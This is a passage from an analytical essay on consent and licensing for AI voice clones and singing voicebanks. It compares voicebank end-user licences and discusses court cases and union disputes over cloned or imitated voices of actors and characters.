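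The strength of Potter's complaint depends on the wording of her contract. Train announcements help blind passengers, so a company could argue that they count as accessibility, although few actors would expect the word to cover them. A description that names the product and the kind of customer would leave less room for this argument. Potter also had no quick way to withdraw, because ScotRail got its permission from ReadSpeaker rather than from her.

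### What voice actors report

For *PRAC3*, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 20 professional voice actors with 4 to 20 years of experience. One was the original male voice of a major company's voice assistant. He signed without a lawyer, and his contract covered use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". His voice later appeared in commercials, explainer videos and a video game without further pay, and he learned from his daughter and a friend that the company was renting it to others. He knew he was recording for a voice assistant, but knowing this was of little use to him because the contract was so broad.

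Other actors described contract terms that never reached the people who needed to see them. One audiobook contract allowed voice replication in an "Exhibit A" that the publisher signed and the narrator never saw. A game actor had a clause forbidding AI, but the developers never saw it and synthesized the actor's voice anyway. Several participants attach the National Association of Voice Actors' AI rider, a short standard addition to a contract. Putting the terms in a separate document makes them harder to overlook during negotiations, but someone also has to give the rider to the people who handle the audio to prevent what happened to the game actor.

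Five of the 20 actors said they had heard their auditions in released work they were never hired for. Auditions have few formal protections. Clients often require actors to sign confidentiality agreements but promise nothing in return, so actors look for warning signs, such as a request for an unusually long sample.

The same suspicion appears in the larger *V.O.I.C.E* study. Sharma and colleagues collected 1,067 reports of harm or feared harm from 187 people in the United States, 96 of them voice actors. One actor in a well-known game said the company had cloned her voice to redo faulty lines, a job for which studios normally call the actor back. The clone voiced the same character in the same game, but she had not agreed to its creation, and she lost a day's work. Under AB 2602, a studio might argue that such repairs fit the fundamental character of her recording, but that argument would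 only keep a vague replica clause enforceable and would not supply a permission that her contract lacks.

Neither study can be used to estimate how common these problems are. Participants volunteered, some of their reports describe suspicions or fears, and the 2026 team says its work does not measure prevalence. The studies are better evidence of how consent goes wrong, and the actors' accounts of this closely resemble the court cases.

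### Consent given under pressure for work

One objection to relying on consent at all is that many actors can't afford to refuse. A client can choose from hundreds of voices, while an actor may have only one offer that week. The former voice-assistant actor described being handed a contract and knowing "you got to sign it there". He and his agent turned down a different job when the client would not promise to keep AI out of it, but most of the 20 actors had no agent. Sharma and colleagues found that actors with little experience and few resources tended to accept unclear terms.

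The usual reply is that nearly everyone works because they need money, and the law still enforces their contracts. If financial need made consent invalid, only well-off singers could sell a voicebank, and a rule meant to protect Ruta would take away a source of her income. The reply seems right that an agreement made under ordinary financial pressure can count as consent, but it doesn't show that every term deserves enforcement. Courts and legislatures already refuse to enforce some terms that workers accept, such as pay below the minimum wage.

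AB 2602 helps actors with the least bargaining power only a little. A lawyer would probably cost more than the fee for a $400 job, so a performer will usually have to rely on the law's requirement that the clause be specific. A specific clause lets her see what she is giving up, but it doesn't make refusing any easier. A ban on making consent to a replica a condition of the job would address the pressure to agree more directly, but neither AB 2602 nor the NO FAKES Act contains one. Even with such a ban, a client could quietly choose an actor who is known to agree. Union agreements can reduce that risk by setting the same minimum consent terms for everyone a client might hire under them.

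### Withdrawing consent from a trained model

The other objection is that withdrawing consent has little effect once a model has been trained. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, and there is no simple way to pick out the changes that came from Ruta's voice. Sharma and colleagues conclude that voice data is nearly impossible to trace or retract once it is in models and has spread across platforms.

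How much of this is true depends on how the company made the voice. If it built a voicebank from Ruta's recordings alone, it can delete the database and stop selling it, although copies remain on buyers' computers. If it trained a shared model on recordings of thousands of people, deleting hers doesn't remove what the model learned from them, and reliably removing her influence would mean retraining without her recordings. But the company can still stop offering her named voice, as Lovo said it had done with Kyle Snow. That would end most of the use that Lehrman complained of, even if traces of his voice remained in the system.

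With zero-shot cloning, removing Ruta from the training data achieves even less, because a user can still supply a clip of her voice. She needs the company to refuse that clip through checks built into its cloning tool.

Even if nothing is deleted, withdrawing permission also means that anyone who needed it and keeps generating the speaker's voice is acting without consent. Under European data-protection law, a person who has consented to the use of her data may withdraw that consent at any time, but earlier use remains lawful. Companies can sometimes avoid this right to withdraw by relying on a contract instead of consent as their legal basis. The NO FAKES Act would similarly protect earlier work by letting a film or recording that contains a licensed replica stay in use after the licence expires, on the terms of that licence.

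The main commercial worry about withdrawal is that a singer could change her mind and force a studio to pull a game from sale. Protecting finished work in this way prevents that, but a company would still pay less for a voice it might lose next year. Ruta might accept a lower fee in exchange for the right to end sales of Pim's voicebank on six months' notice, with existing songs left online. The end-user licence would determine whether people who had already bought the voicebank could keep making new songs.

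## What voicebank licences let buyers do

Some end-user licences let the company that issued them stop a buyer from making new songs with the voice. Crypton Future Media's *初音ミク V6 エンドユーザー使用許諾契約書*, the licence for the singing voice Hatsune Miku V6, lets Crypton end a buyer's licence at any time by giving notice. The buyer must then destroy the software but can keep selling songs already made with it, because the clause that allows the use of existing singing stays in force.

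A voicebank licence is a standing permission. The voice provider negotiates once with a company, and everyone who then buys the voicebank gets the same terms without asking her. Ruta could not read thousands of songs before their release, and a student who wants to sell forty CDs would not know how to negotiate with her. The licence makes both unnecessary, but Ruta has to decide in general terms about songs that nobody has written yet.

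### The contracts between singer and listener

Many voices need a third contract, in addition to the singer's and the buyer's, because the owner of the voice doesn't make the engine, the software that runs it. The licensors in Bumpy Factory's *END USER LICENSE AGREEMENT* for Kizuna Akari, a Vocaloid 6 voice, are therefore Bumpy Factory, Yamaha and the software publisher Internet Co., but not the singer.

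The singer's contract may be stricter than the buyer's licence. Suppose Ruta's contract rules out political advertising but the end-user licence doesn't mention politics. A buyer who writes a campaign song for Pim has kept to his licence, but the company has probably broken its contract with Ruta. She then has a fairly clear claim against the company, but to sue the buyer she would need a right that doesn't depend on a contract, such as the right of publicity.

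Listeners have no contract with any of these companies. Crypton tries to extend its control to the buyer's own licensees. If a buyer licenses a Miku song to a karaoke company, she must tell the company to contact Crypton first. If she forgets, she has broken her licence, but the karaoke company has made no agreement with Crypton.

### Five licences compared

The table compares the licences for Miku and Akari with three others. Dreamtonics' *Terms of Voice Databases* (2022) cover the voices Dreamtonics itself produces for its singing program, Synthesizer V. en.'s *「CeVIO AI 梵そよぎ」エンドユーザー使用許諾契約書* (2024) covers Soyogi Soyogi, the voice of the Japanese actor Yuki Kaji, for the program CeVIO AI. E.WVox Media's *TERMS OF USAGE* cover a hobbyist's voicebank of the kind amateurs record for UTAU, a free singing program.

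| | Hatsune Miku V6 | Kizuna Akari | Synthesizer V | Soyogi Soyogi | Hobbyist voicebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | None | None | 2 March 2022 | December 2024 | None |
| Commercial use | Yes, but buyers must ask about karaoke, ringtones, devices, games and some videos | Much the same | Yes, with no limit on revenue | Free for individuals in a list of uses | Author decides each case |
| Credit and naming | Buyers must ask before putting the voice's name on a product | Same, for commercial products | Credit optional, but no other name for the voice | Individuals must give credit in commercial work | Must name the author; no other name for the voice |
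| Banned content | Lyrics against public policy; output that violates the singer's or others' personal rights | Same | Obscene output; breaches of privacy or public morals | Lyrics against public morals; harm to others' rights; anything en. finds inappropriate | Sexual content without permission; politics, religion and violence are fine |
| Passing on the voicebank | No, and a second-hand buyer gets no licence | No | No | No resale | No, even after the author discontinues it |
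| Sample packs | No specific rule, but buyers must ask before building output into an instrument or program | Same | No | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Training AI on output | No | No specific rule | No, for AI that generates voices | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Companies | Must ask before using output on commercial recordings | Same, and also for broadcasting and internet delivery | One licence for each person who uses the voice | Must ask before any use | No specific rule |

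All five owners forbid buyers to pass on the voicebank, but they differ much more over what buyers may do with the output. Dreamtonics gives buyers the most freedom to make money from it, while the hobbyist gives almost no standing permission for commercial work. The hobbyist can also ask for any published song to be removed at any time. Someone who records, builds and gives away a voice herself can keep this much control, but a company would struggle to sell a voice on such terms.

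The content rules would not help Ruta much with a song for a party she detests. A campaign song for a lawful party is not obviously against public policy, so a Miku-style licence would probably stop it only if the song violated her personal rights. Bushiroad Music, which sells the singing voices of the anime band characters Popy and Rose, has a more useful rule. Its November 2022 terms forbid songs that give the impression of supporting a particular person, party or religious organisation.

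The companies have similar worries about AI training and sample packs, which are collections of short clips for use in other people's music. Enough clean clips of a voice would let someone build a rival voicebank without licensing the original. By March 2022, Dreamtonics had forbidden buyers to feed output into a singing or speech model, which prevents both uses from producing a rival voicebank. Crypton forbids using output to develop "generative AI or other related technologies", which would also cover a system that composes instrumental music.

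Where a licence has no specific rule on training, a general rule may still apply. Akari's licensors forbid publishing output that might violate the singer's publicity rights, and this could cover songs made with a clone. The rule would be harder to apply to a buyer who trains a clone and keeps it private.

Bushiroad's terms became stricter when it brought the voices of Popy and Rose to another engine. In its 2022 terms for CeVIO AI, Bushiroad told individuals to contact it before selling songs through either of two named distributors. Bushiroad Music's terms for Synthesizer V, dated 1 December 2023, made its prior consent an explicit condition and added a ban on using output to generate voice models. Dreamtonics, which makes Synthesizer V, already had a very similar ban in its own licence, so it may have prompted part of the change.

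### Why buyers may not invent a singer

Naming rules differ between companies. en. wants individuals to credit the voice when they sell a song, whereas Crypton wants buyers to ask before they put the words "Hatsune Miku" on a product, presumably to protect its trademark. Dreamtonics lets buyers leave the singer out of the credits, but they may not credit an invented singer. It kept that restriction in its *Synthesizer V Studio 2 Pro エンドユーザー使用許諾契約書* (2025).

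Synthesizer V users argued about this rule in a forum thread, *Voice attribution for lipsync music video*. A participant called Claire defended it as a way to stop people from deceiving their audience. Others compared the voice to a synthesizer preset and wanted Dreamtonics to treat it as the music industry treats samples. They pointed out that the user shapes each phrase. That is a fair argument against a duty to credit the voice, which Dreamtonics does not impose, but a weaker one against a ban on false credits, because a listener who reads "vocals by Tom" will think that Tom sang. Claire suggested "vocal programmer" for people who want credit for their part.

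A false name can also hurt the voice provider. If Ruta's voice becomes popular as "Zara", people who like it will look for Zara, and those who recognise Ruta may think she is working under a false name. But the name a licence permits is usually the product's. People who hear a song by "Pim" can't trace the voice to Ruta unless the company has said publicly that she recorded it. Lovo's official name for Paul Lehrman's voice, "Kyle Snow", also hid his identity.

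The thread began with a user's complaint that he would have to negotiate a special licence with Dreamtonics for a music video in which an invented performer would lip-sync to the voice. Crypton and Akari's licensors expressly require buyers to ask before using the output in a commercial video in which a person or character appears to sing it. Yamaha's *VOCALOID6 Product END USER LICENSE AGREEMENT*, for voices that Yamaha licenses alone, has no such rule. Its only special condition on commercial use concerns Yamaha's trademarks and the voice's name, and the English text of that condition breaks off before stating what the buyer must do.

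### Singing and speech

Licences for singing voices deal at length with karaoke, ringtones and CDs, which matter little to a buyer who needs a narrator. Techno-Speech, which makes the VoiSona programs, offers a Japanese speech voice called Chis-A. Under Techno-Speech's guidelines, individuals and companies may use the voice's output for free, even commercially, if they credit the voice. Under its guidelines for Futaba Minato, a singing voice on the same platform, commercial users may need permission from the voice's owner, Gasoline Alley, or have to pay a fee.

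This difference may reflect who owns the voices as well as whether they speak or sing. Techno-Speech manages Chis-A itself and may want as many people as possible to use its software, while Gasoline Alley has a singer to promote. But businesses also buy speech voices for manuals and training videos, and would buy from someone else if they had to ask permission for each one.

Techno-Speech asks users of Chis-A to avoid content biased towards a particular ideology, religion or political position, and the guidelines for Kaji's singing voice include the same request. Stricter content rules would make sense for speech, which carries a greater risk for the actor because listeners can mistake a spoken sentence for her own statement more easily than a lyric.

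A singing licence may also need to cover speech. Dreamtonics forbids buyers to use sung output as input for a speech model, since the model could learn a singer's tone from her songs and generate speech with it.

### What the voice provider agreed to

Buyers' licences are easy to find, but singers' contracts are almost always secret, including those behind Miku and Akari. The closest public example is Techno-Speech's *VoiSonaボイスライブラリ登録サービス利用規約* (dated 1 September 2022, revised 20 June 2024), which sets the terms for adding other companies' voices to VoiSona. It covers the stage between the singer's contract and the buyer's licence.

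The owner of the voice guarantees that it holds all the necessary rights and that users will not infringe anyone else's. This guarantee covers the singer's consent, and the terms do not require the owner to show Techno-Speech her contract. The owner may add its own rules for buyers if they don't conflict with VoiSona's general terms, and it gets a share of the revenue.

The owner cannot leave for three years, and the agreement then renews on the same terms unless one side objects in writing at least a month beforehand. This could conflict with a singer's right to withdraw. If Ruta had negotiated the right to end sales of her voice on six months' notice, an owner that had just signed with Techno-Speech could not honour her notice without breaking its agreement with the company.

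When the agreement ends, users keep the right to use audio they already made. The list of surviving clauses does not include Techno-Speech's right to let users run the voice, although VoiSona sells some voices outright. The separate signed contracts, which also contain the formula for the owner's share, may cover this, but both sides must keep them confidential.

### Yuki Kaji's voice project

Unusually for a voice provider, Kaji started the project himself. He played Eren Yeager in the anime *Attack on Titan*, and his project, Soyogi Fractal, has released singing software and an app for conversations with a character, Soyogi Soyogi. In an October 2024 essay, he wrote that the internet was full of unauthorised deepfake audio, and he blamed the people who upload and enjoy it rather than the technology. He argued that high-quality official software, protected by guidelines, would give creators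 more freedom to use his voice. He also hoped the memes they made would reach him and lead to new work.

The company en. runs the project and licenses the voice. When the Justice Ministry's panel heard Kaji in May 2026, it listed him as a voice actor and the chief executive of a voice-AI business. He therefore probably has a say on both sides of the first contract, whose terms are not public. Few singers would have as much influence over what buyers may do with their voices.

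Even so, his voice comes with different rules on different engines. Under the CeVIO AI licence, en. lets individuals sell songs without paying a fee if they credit the voice. On VoiSona, they may need en.'s permission or have to pay it a fee, according to guidelines Techno-Speech (2024) published on 21 November. Techno-Speech's *VoiSona Terms of Use* forbid military uses, harm to the voice actor's reputation, and using any output to train voice-generating AI. The CeVIO AI licence has no explicit rule against training or military use, so en. would have to rely on the licence's general ban on conduct en. considers inappropriate.

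### Moving a voice to a newer engine

Hatsune Miku, voiced by the actor Saki Fujita, went on sale in 2007, when Vocaloid still worked by joining recorded fragments of a voice. Two years later Internet Co. released Megpoid, recorded by Megumi Nakajima, for the same system. Megpoid now also exists as an AI voice, licensed under Internet Co.'s 2023 *Synthesizer V AI Megpoid End-User License Agreement*. A contract from 2009 might well have covered later versions of the product, but a singer at that time would probably have expected those versions to have a cleaner database of recordings, which is a smaller change than a model that learns how she phrases a song.

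The contracts that would show whether the original singers agreed to that change are not public. Nakajima may have signed a new agreement, or an old one may have been broad enough to cover it. A company that wants a good AI voice may often have to call the singer back for new sessions, because a model learns little about natural singing from the evenly sung recordings made for the older engines. She can then negotiate. If the company reuses the old recordings, she may not hear about it. Under the Beijing Internet Court's reasoning in the case of the voice actor Yin, owning those recordings would not give the company the right to make an AI version of the singer's voice.

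Moving a voice between AI engines involves fewer surprises for the singer, but it can also happen without a new recording session. In May 2023 Techno-Speech added Yuzuki Yukari Rei, a CeVIO AI voice from Bumpy Factory, to VoiSona with equivalent sound quality, according to its *AI 歌唱ソフト「VoiSona」の追加ボイスライブラリとして「結月ゆかり 麗」が搭載* (2023). That September it gave free VoiSona versions of this and three other voices to everyone who had them on CeVIO AI, as announced in its *CeVIO AI 版ソングボイス「さとうささら・#kzn・結月ゆかり 麗・双葉湊音」をお持ちの全ユーザーに VoiSona 版の同ソングボイスを無償提供開始* (2023). Techno-Speech's contract with a voice's owner also lets it modify and adapt the voice to run on the latest VoiSona. A singer who wants a say in such upgrades has to get it in her own contract with the owner.

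### Strangers, translations and enforcement

A stranger who downloads a Miku song and trains a voice clone on it has not accepted Crypton's licence, so its ban on training does not bind him. Crypton can hold the buyer who made the song responsible if she intentionally let him do it or encouraged him, but not simply because she put the song online.

Buyers outside Japan may also misread what they have accepted. Only the Japanese text of the Miku licence is binding, and the English translation differs from it. The English list of prohibited uses makes an exception for uses that copyright or other law permits, but the Japanese list does not. The difference matters for training, because Japanese copyright law allows a good deal of it. A buyer in another country who wants to dispute the point must do so in Japanese, before a single arbitrator in Tokyo.

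The English VoiSona terms are also for reference only, and they seem out of date. They define paid contracts only as subscriptions, while the Japanese terms in Techno-Speech's *VoiSona 雨衣 ソフトウェア使用許諾契約書* (2025) also include outright purchases. In its 2022 licence, Dreamtonics reserves the right to change its terms without notice and with immediate effect, so a standing permission is not always fixed.

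There is little public evidence that companies enforce these terms. In the forum thread, Claire mentions a Chinese user who had credited himself as the singer of a Synthesizer V song and resolved the problem by changing the credit. Dreamtonics acknowledges reports of unauthorised business activities and trademark use in its *Statement on Business Activities Related to Synthesizer V*, but mainly disclaims responsibility for them. No court seems to have published a judgment on a breach of a voicebank licence. Perhaps most buyers comply, or companies settle disputes quietly. Companies may also miss many breaches, since nobody can tell by listening to a finished model whether it was trained on Miku songs.

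### Do cheap licences draw people away from clones?

Kaji's argument partly addresses this weakness. A company doesn't have to catch everyone who might use an unlicensed clone if the official voice is better, affordable and safe to use. His singing voice costs 880 yen a month, 6,600 yen a year or 13,200 yen outright, according to VoiSona's *Soyogi Soyogi*. A songwriter who wants to publish under her own name can pay this small amount and not have to worry about a takedown.

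The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Prices and clear terms show that a lawful option exists, but they don't show that anyone chose it over a clone. A better test would be to count the clones of an actor's voice before and after the actor releases an official one, and compare the change with that for similar actors who never released one. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

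The available evidence is less encouraging. The Japan Actors Union told the Justice Ministry's panel that the cloning site Fish Audio had removed 128 items at the union's request in July 2025, and that new suspected clones were still appearing. Most of the actors concerned probably had no official voice for sale, so this does not refute Kaji, but it does show that clones persist in a country with many licensed voices. Kaji told the panel that, after about three years of running the project, he had found strong distrust of AI among artists and creators, which he attributed mainly to disgust at unauthorised cloning. If he is right, clones may be driving people away from licensed voices too.

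A cheap licence also doesn't help people who want a use it forbids. The union's representative described clones that make famous actors read obscene lines, a use en. would not allow at any price. A songwriter who likes the sound of Kaji's voice can use Soyogi Soyogi, but it doesn't help someone who wants to hear Eren Yeager sing, because the licence gives no rights in that character.

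## Characters, personas and the actors who voice them

Anyone who wants to hear Eren Yeager sing is asking for a character, an invented figure with a name, an appearance and a history. Different people can draw, write or perform a character, and the company or artist that owns it decides who may do so commercially. When the Japanese children's series *Doraemon* replaced its main voice cast in 2005, viewers kept watching the same character. But a voice belongs to one person. Yuki Kaji sounds like himself both when he plays Eren and in everyday conversation.

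A persona is the public identity by which an audience knows a real person, made up of their name, manner, catchphrases, roles and voice. Kaji's persona includes Eren, because many people know him mainly through that role, but it also includes his interviews and his voice project. Nobody can recast a persona. An AI copy can use a character, a persona or a voice without the others. For example, a silent drawing of Eren uses only the character, and a weather report in Kaji's voice doesn't use Eren.

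### How the Piapro Character License came about

Crypton released the Hatsune Miku music software in August 2007 with one illustration of the character and a few facts about her, such as her height and weight. It published no manga or anime that would have fixed her personality. The software sold 40,000 copies in a year, when a few thousand counted as a big hit for music software, according to *ピアプロ・キャラクター・ライセンスのできるまで* (Hishiyama, 2014), a talk by the Crypton legal officer who worked on the Piapro Character License. One fan would write a song, another would draw Miku, a third would build a 3D model of her, and a fourth would combine them in a video.

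This was legally awkward, because drawing somebody else's character often infringes copyright in Japan. Manga publishers mostly ignore fan works without approving them, and seldom give permission when asked. Crypton thought it would be insincere to stay silent about the works that had made Miku popular, but it could not answer every request separately.

In December 2007 Crypton published a short guideline for individuals and fan circles, which allowed non-commercial works but not games, solid objects or costumes. The company had fan conventions in mind and did not try to cover everything people might do online. The same month it opened Piapro, a website where fans share songs, drawings and lyrics for non-commercial use. Piapro established what fans could do with one another's work, but they had no general permission from Crypton to use the character until the Piapro Character License in 2009.

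The licence lets people make their own works about Miku and five other Crypton characters, publish or perform them, and use the characters' names in the titles, free of charge. They may not take payment of any kind, and they generally have to create something new instead of reusing the official picture. They must also respect the reputation of the characters and the artists. A fan who only wants to recover the cost of materials can register the work with Crypton through the Piapro Link system. Any use by a company counts as commercial and requires an ordinary contract.

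Fans cannot pass on the permission Crypton gives them to use Hatsune Miku. If one fan draws Miku and another repaints the drawing, the second fan's permission to use Miku comes directly from Crypton. She needs the first fan's agreement only for what he added.

Hishiyama says the licence's effect is extremely hard to measure, since fans would probably have drawn Miku anyway. Publishing rules also made work for Crypton. Unlike a company that refuses everything, it has to explain each refusal in a way that fits its rules, and it risks being drawn into quarrels between fans. Hishiyama believes open approval earned Crypton lasting support. That seems plausible, although he is describing his own company's policy and has no comparison to offer.

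### Drawings and names, but not the voice

The licence defines a character as a work of visual art that expresses an abstract idea, distinguished from others by its name, voice, appearance and personality. Miku's voice is therefore part of what makes her recognisable, but Crypton licenses the picture. Hishiyama explains that Japanese law has no general "character right". Copyright protects drawings, while trademark and unfair-competition law can protect names.

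On 14 December 2012 Crypton also released the original illustrations under CC BY-NC, a standard Creative Commons copyright licence that allows non-commercial copying and adaptation with credit. *For Creators*, Crypton Future Media's page for fans abroad, explains that the Piapro licence would be difficult to translate because it depends so much on Japanese law and pop culture. Fans in any country may choose either licence. The Creative Commons licence lets them copy the official illustration unchanged but requires credit, which the Piapro licence only encourages.

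Crypton licenses Miku's voice separately from her character. Its licence for the original 2007 software and its newer *PIAPRO CHARACTERS SUPER PACK エンドユーザー使用許諾契約書* both cover the software and the audio made with it, and both refer users to separate guidelines for the character. A songwriter who owns the software may therefore sell a song in Miku's voice but needs further permission to sell it with her picture on the cover. Someone who only draws Miku gets no right to use her voice.

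The fans' own work is also outside both licences. By the end of 2012 they had made 95,000 songs and more than 500,000 artworks, according to Creative Commons' *Hatsune Miku Joins the CC Community* (2012). Crypton Future Media tells readers not to reuse these without the maker's permission. A fan can put a Creative Commons licence on her own drawing of Miku, but it must be non-commercial, because she can't give away commercial rights that Crypton has kept.

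Saki Fujita, Miku's voice provider, is not a party to either licence. The Piapro licence forbids users from infringing other people's rights, which would include hers, but it doesn't specify those rights.

Other companies' terms have much the same structure, with different limits. Internet Co.'s guideline for the singer Otomachi Una lets individuals and fan circles share non-commercial works but excludes solid objects and costumes, as Crypton's first guideline did. Its definition of "commercial" includes any use that benefits the user, such as promoting a product, even if nobody pays for the work. Bushiroad's terms for the BanG Dream! voices Popy and Rose define a character as a name, shape, form, design, story or worldview, without mentioning the voice. Under that definition, someone who writes a story set in that world may be using the character even without drawing either singer.

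A character can also borrow from a real performer's persona. INTERNET Co., Ltd.'s *Permissions and VOCALOID™ characters guidelines* list "Gackpoid" and "Camui Gackpo" among the names the company controls. Both names are based on that of Gackt, the rock singer who recorded the voice. The company can permit a fan to draw the character, a purple-haired samurai, but an advertiser who used the name to suggest that Gackt endorsed a drink would also need Gackt's permission.

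### An AI cover in an anime character's voice

The licences separate character from voice fairly easily because Miku had not previously existed as a role. The separation is harder for an actor in an anime series, because the audience gets to know her voice and the character together.

The Japanese Justice Ministry's panel analyzed such a case as a variant of its AI cover example. The user again posts the song and earns money from it, but the voice now closely resembles the one voice actor X uses for anime character C. The user titles the recording "I had C sing B's song" and never mentions X.

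The panel nevertheless concluded that the user infringes X's right of publicity. According to the Justice Ministry's summary, a voice actor's voice can attract customers because of a character she plays, and people listen to the recording mainly for that voice. As in the singer's case, the title counts against the user, here because C's name identifies X. X can therefore claim damages from the user and ask the platform to delete the recording. In a guide for its members, the Japan Actors Union also says that role names and images can identify an actor, but it warns that use without permission is not always unlawful.

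The panel's reasoning works best if character C has had only one actor. At least two famous actors have voiced Doraemon, so a listener would have to hear the recording to know which one the AI had copied. If the recording resembled neither of them, the title would still use the character, but no actor would have much of a claim.

People other than X may also have a claim. The panel thought that a voice combined with a character, or with a well-known line, could sometimes identify a business under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. Whoever has a business interest in that combination would then hold the claim, and this could be a production company. If the user also puts C's picture in the video, the owner of the drawing may have a copyright claim.

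The example describes a common practice. In May 2026, a group of voice actors told the panel how people misuse their voices, and they listed AI covers first. They said they objected only to models trained on their voices without permission, not to generative AI itself.

### miHoYo and the voices of 63 characters

In China, the game company miHoYo sued as the owner of the characters. In 2025 it discovered that an AI voice changer offered the voices of 63 characters from its role-playing game *Genshin Impact*. Users who bought a voice pack could sound like the character in live voice chat. The software company advertised the packs with the game's characters and animated scenes, used adapted character portraits as their icons and let customers listen to original lines from the game.

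On 30 June 2026 the Pudong New Area People's Court in Shanghai ordered the software company to stop the infringement and pay 750,000 yuan, or about $112,000 (Zotomayor, 2026, *AI voice service ordered to pay miHoYo $112K after reproducing the voices*). miHoYo had asked for 5 million. The Chinese news site The Paper reported that the court refused to treat all the company's revenue as profit from the infringement because the company sold more than 500 voice packs. The company appealed and then withdrew the appeal, which made the judgment final.

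Using the pictures and scenes infringed copyright, but the court dealt with the voices under unfair-competition law. It found that players recognised the game by its characters' voices, and that the software company had imitated the whole presentation closely enough to make people think miHoYo had authorised the packs.

Wu (2026) reports in *米哈游诉AI变声软件判赔75万元* that the software company admitted training its model on about a minute of character audio mixed with other recordings. But the company argued that the result varied with each user's own voice, and that any rights in the voices belonged to the actors. The second argument is reasonable, because the characters' voices are produced by the actors.

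Judge Xu Hongtao gave China National Radio two reasons why miHoYo could sue. First, the designers decide a character's sex, abilities and other traits before an actor voices it, so the voice depends more on the character's design than on the actor's own personality. Second, the actors had signed over the property interests in their performances to miHoYo.

The contracts seem the stronger reason. *Genshin Impact* has separate Chinese, Japanese, English and Korean casts, so the same character design results in a different voice in each language. A brief can describe a cheerful young archer, but it can't specify exactly how she will sound. Even so, players may associate the voice with the game without knowing who recorded it, and the unfair-competition claim depends on that association.

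The actors still have their own rights. Xu said that protecting the company's commercial sign was compatible with protecting the actors' personality rights, and Li Zhenwu, a lawyer Wu interviewed, thought the actors could still sue over the same model. China's Supreme People's Court has also told judges to support people when a company trains on their voices without consent and produces an identifiable synthetic voice. But the 750,000 yuan goes to miHoYo, and any share for the actors would depend on their contracts.

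miHoYo's win also does not show that it could clone the actors' voices itself, since owning the recordings was not enough in Yin's case before the Beijing Internet Court. A character's owner may have a strong enough interest in the character's voice to stop a competitor from using it, but still need the actor's permission to build a model of it.

It is less clear whether a similar voice pack with no *Genshin Impact* names or pictures would be unfair competition. Li believed it could be if players connected the sound with the game. However, the court relied on the company's overall imitation and said that businesses may borrow basic features of a voice. The judgment had not been published when Li gave his opinion, so he could not check how much weight the judges gave to the sound alone.

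### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

In May 2025 Epic Games added an AI version of Darth Vader, the *Star Wars* villain, to its online game *Fortnite*. Players could talk to him, and he replied in a copy of the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the previous September. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Replica* calls this the first major AI recreation of Jones's voice in a commercial franchise since his death.

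Epic had the permissions that were missing in Shanghai. Lucasfilm, which owns Darth Vader, had licensed the character, and Jones's estate consented to the copy of his voice. Carcasole reports in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* that Jones had also signed an agreement with the voice-cloning company Respeecher that allowed the use of his archived recordings.

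The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, objected anyway. On 19 May it filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces American labour law, against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed its union agreement. The union said it welcomed the right of members and their estates to control digital replicas, but complained that Llama had replaced human performers without telling the union or bargaining over terms. Those performers included actors who had previously matched Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in video games. According to IPWatchdog's *SAG-AFTRA Says Fortnite’s Use of AI Instead of Actors Is Unfair* (2025), the union relied on the parts of the National Labor Relations Act that forbid employers to interfere with workers' rights or refuse to bargain with their union.

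Epic had not copied the actors who had imitated Jones, so they could not have objected on that ground. They had lost a type of work, which the right of publicity doesn't protect. The charge is only an accusation, but it shows why a dispute may continue even when everyone whose identity is involved has consented.

In a statement quoted in Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Voice Actor Union Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge*, Jones's family said he felt that Vader's voice was "inseparable from the story of Star Wars". The union's complaint suggests that Vader's performer was easier to change than his voice, since other actors had successfully played him in games but the producers wanted them to sound like Jones.

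The claims in the three disputes came from different people:

| | Actor | Estate | Owner of the character | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cover in the Japanese example | Has a publicity claim over the voice | None, as the actor is alive | May have an unfair-competition claim | No claim of its own |
| *Genshin Impact* voice packs | Did not sue, but keeps personal rights | None involved | Sued and won | Not involved |
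| Darth Vader in *Fortnite* | Had licensed his recordings before he died | Consented to the replica | Licensed the character | Claimed a right to bargain over replacing performers |

### Vanna White's robot and the men from *Cheers*

These disputes involved copied voices, but two American cases concerned whether a performer can object when an advertiser or other business merely reminds the public of her or a role she plays.

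Around 1990, Samsung advertised its video recorders with a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery beside a board like the one on the television show *Wheel of Fortune*. The joke was that Samsung's recorders would still be working when a robot had replaced the show's hostess, Vanna White. White had not agreed to the advertisement and sued.

In *White v. Samsung* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the robot in Samsung's advertisement was not White's "likeness" under California's statute, but that she could still sue under the state's common law. The court reasoned that an advertiser can exploit a celebrity's identity without using her name, face or voice. The robot's wig, its dress and the game board suggested little individually, but together they left little doubt about whom Samsung meant. A jury later awarded White $403,000.

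Judge Arthur Alarcon dissented in part. He thought the majority had confused White with her role, since many women wear blonde wigs and gowns, and only the game-show set made people think of her. When the full court declined to rehear the case, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote a second dissent. He warned that the ruling gave celebrities control over anything that brought them to mind, hindering parody and later artists who build on popular culture. He added that it let White interfere with uses of the show that its copyright owner might want to allow.

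That conflict arose in *Wendt v. Host International* (1997). Host ran airport bars modelled on the television comedy *Cheers*, with a licence from Paramount, which owned the show, and put two robots called Bob and Hank in them. George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, who had played the regular customers Norm and Cliff, said the robots looked like them. The same appeals court let the case go to a jury. Ratzenberger accepted that he had no rights in Cliff, but the judges held that an actor does not lose control of his own likeness by playing a character.

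Kozinski dissented again when the court refused a rehearing. Almost any recognisable Norm would remind people of Wendt, so an actor's veto over his likeness could become a veto over the character. Paramount owned Norm but might be unable to license him for much besides reruns.

The objection is stronger in *Wendt* than in most voice cases. Viewers know Norm by his build, his bar stool and his face, and it may be impossible to portray him convincingly without copying Wendt's likeness. An animation studio can usually recast a part, as *Doraemon*'s makers did, and a game studio can hire another actor who doesn't imitate the first. If Ruta controlled her own voice, the game studio could still use the smuggler character, although some players would miss the old version.

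*White* goes further than a rule about voices needs to. Samsung's robot copied neither White's voice nor her face, so the NO FAKES Act, which would cover only voices and visual likenesses, would presumably not apply to it.

### Sorting a copy

A practical way to tell which of these a copy uses is to change one ingredient at a time.

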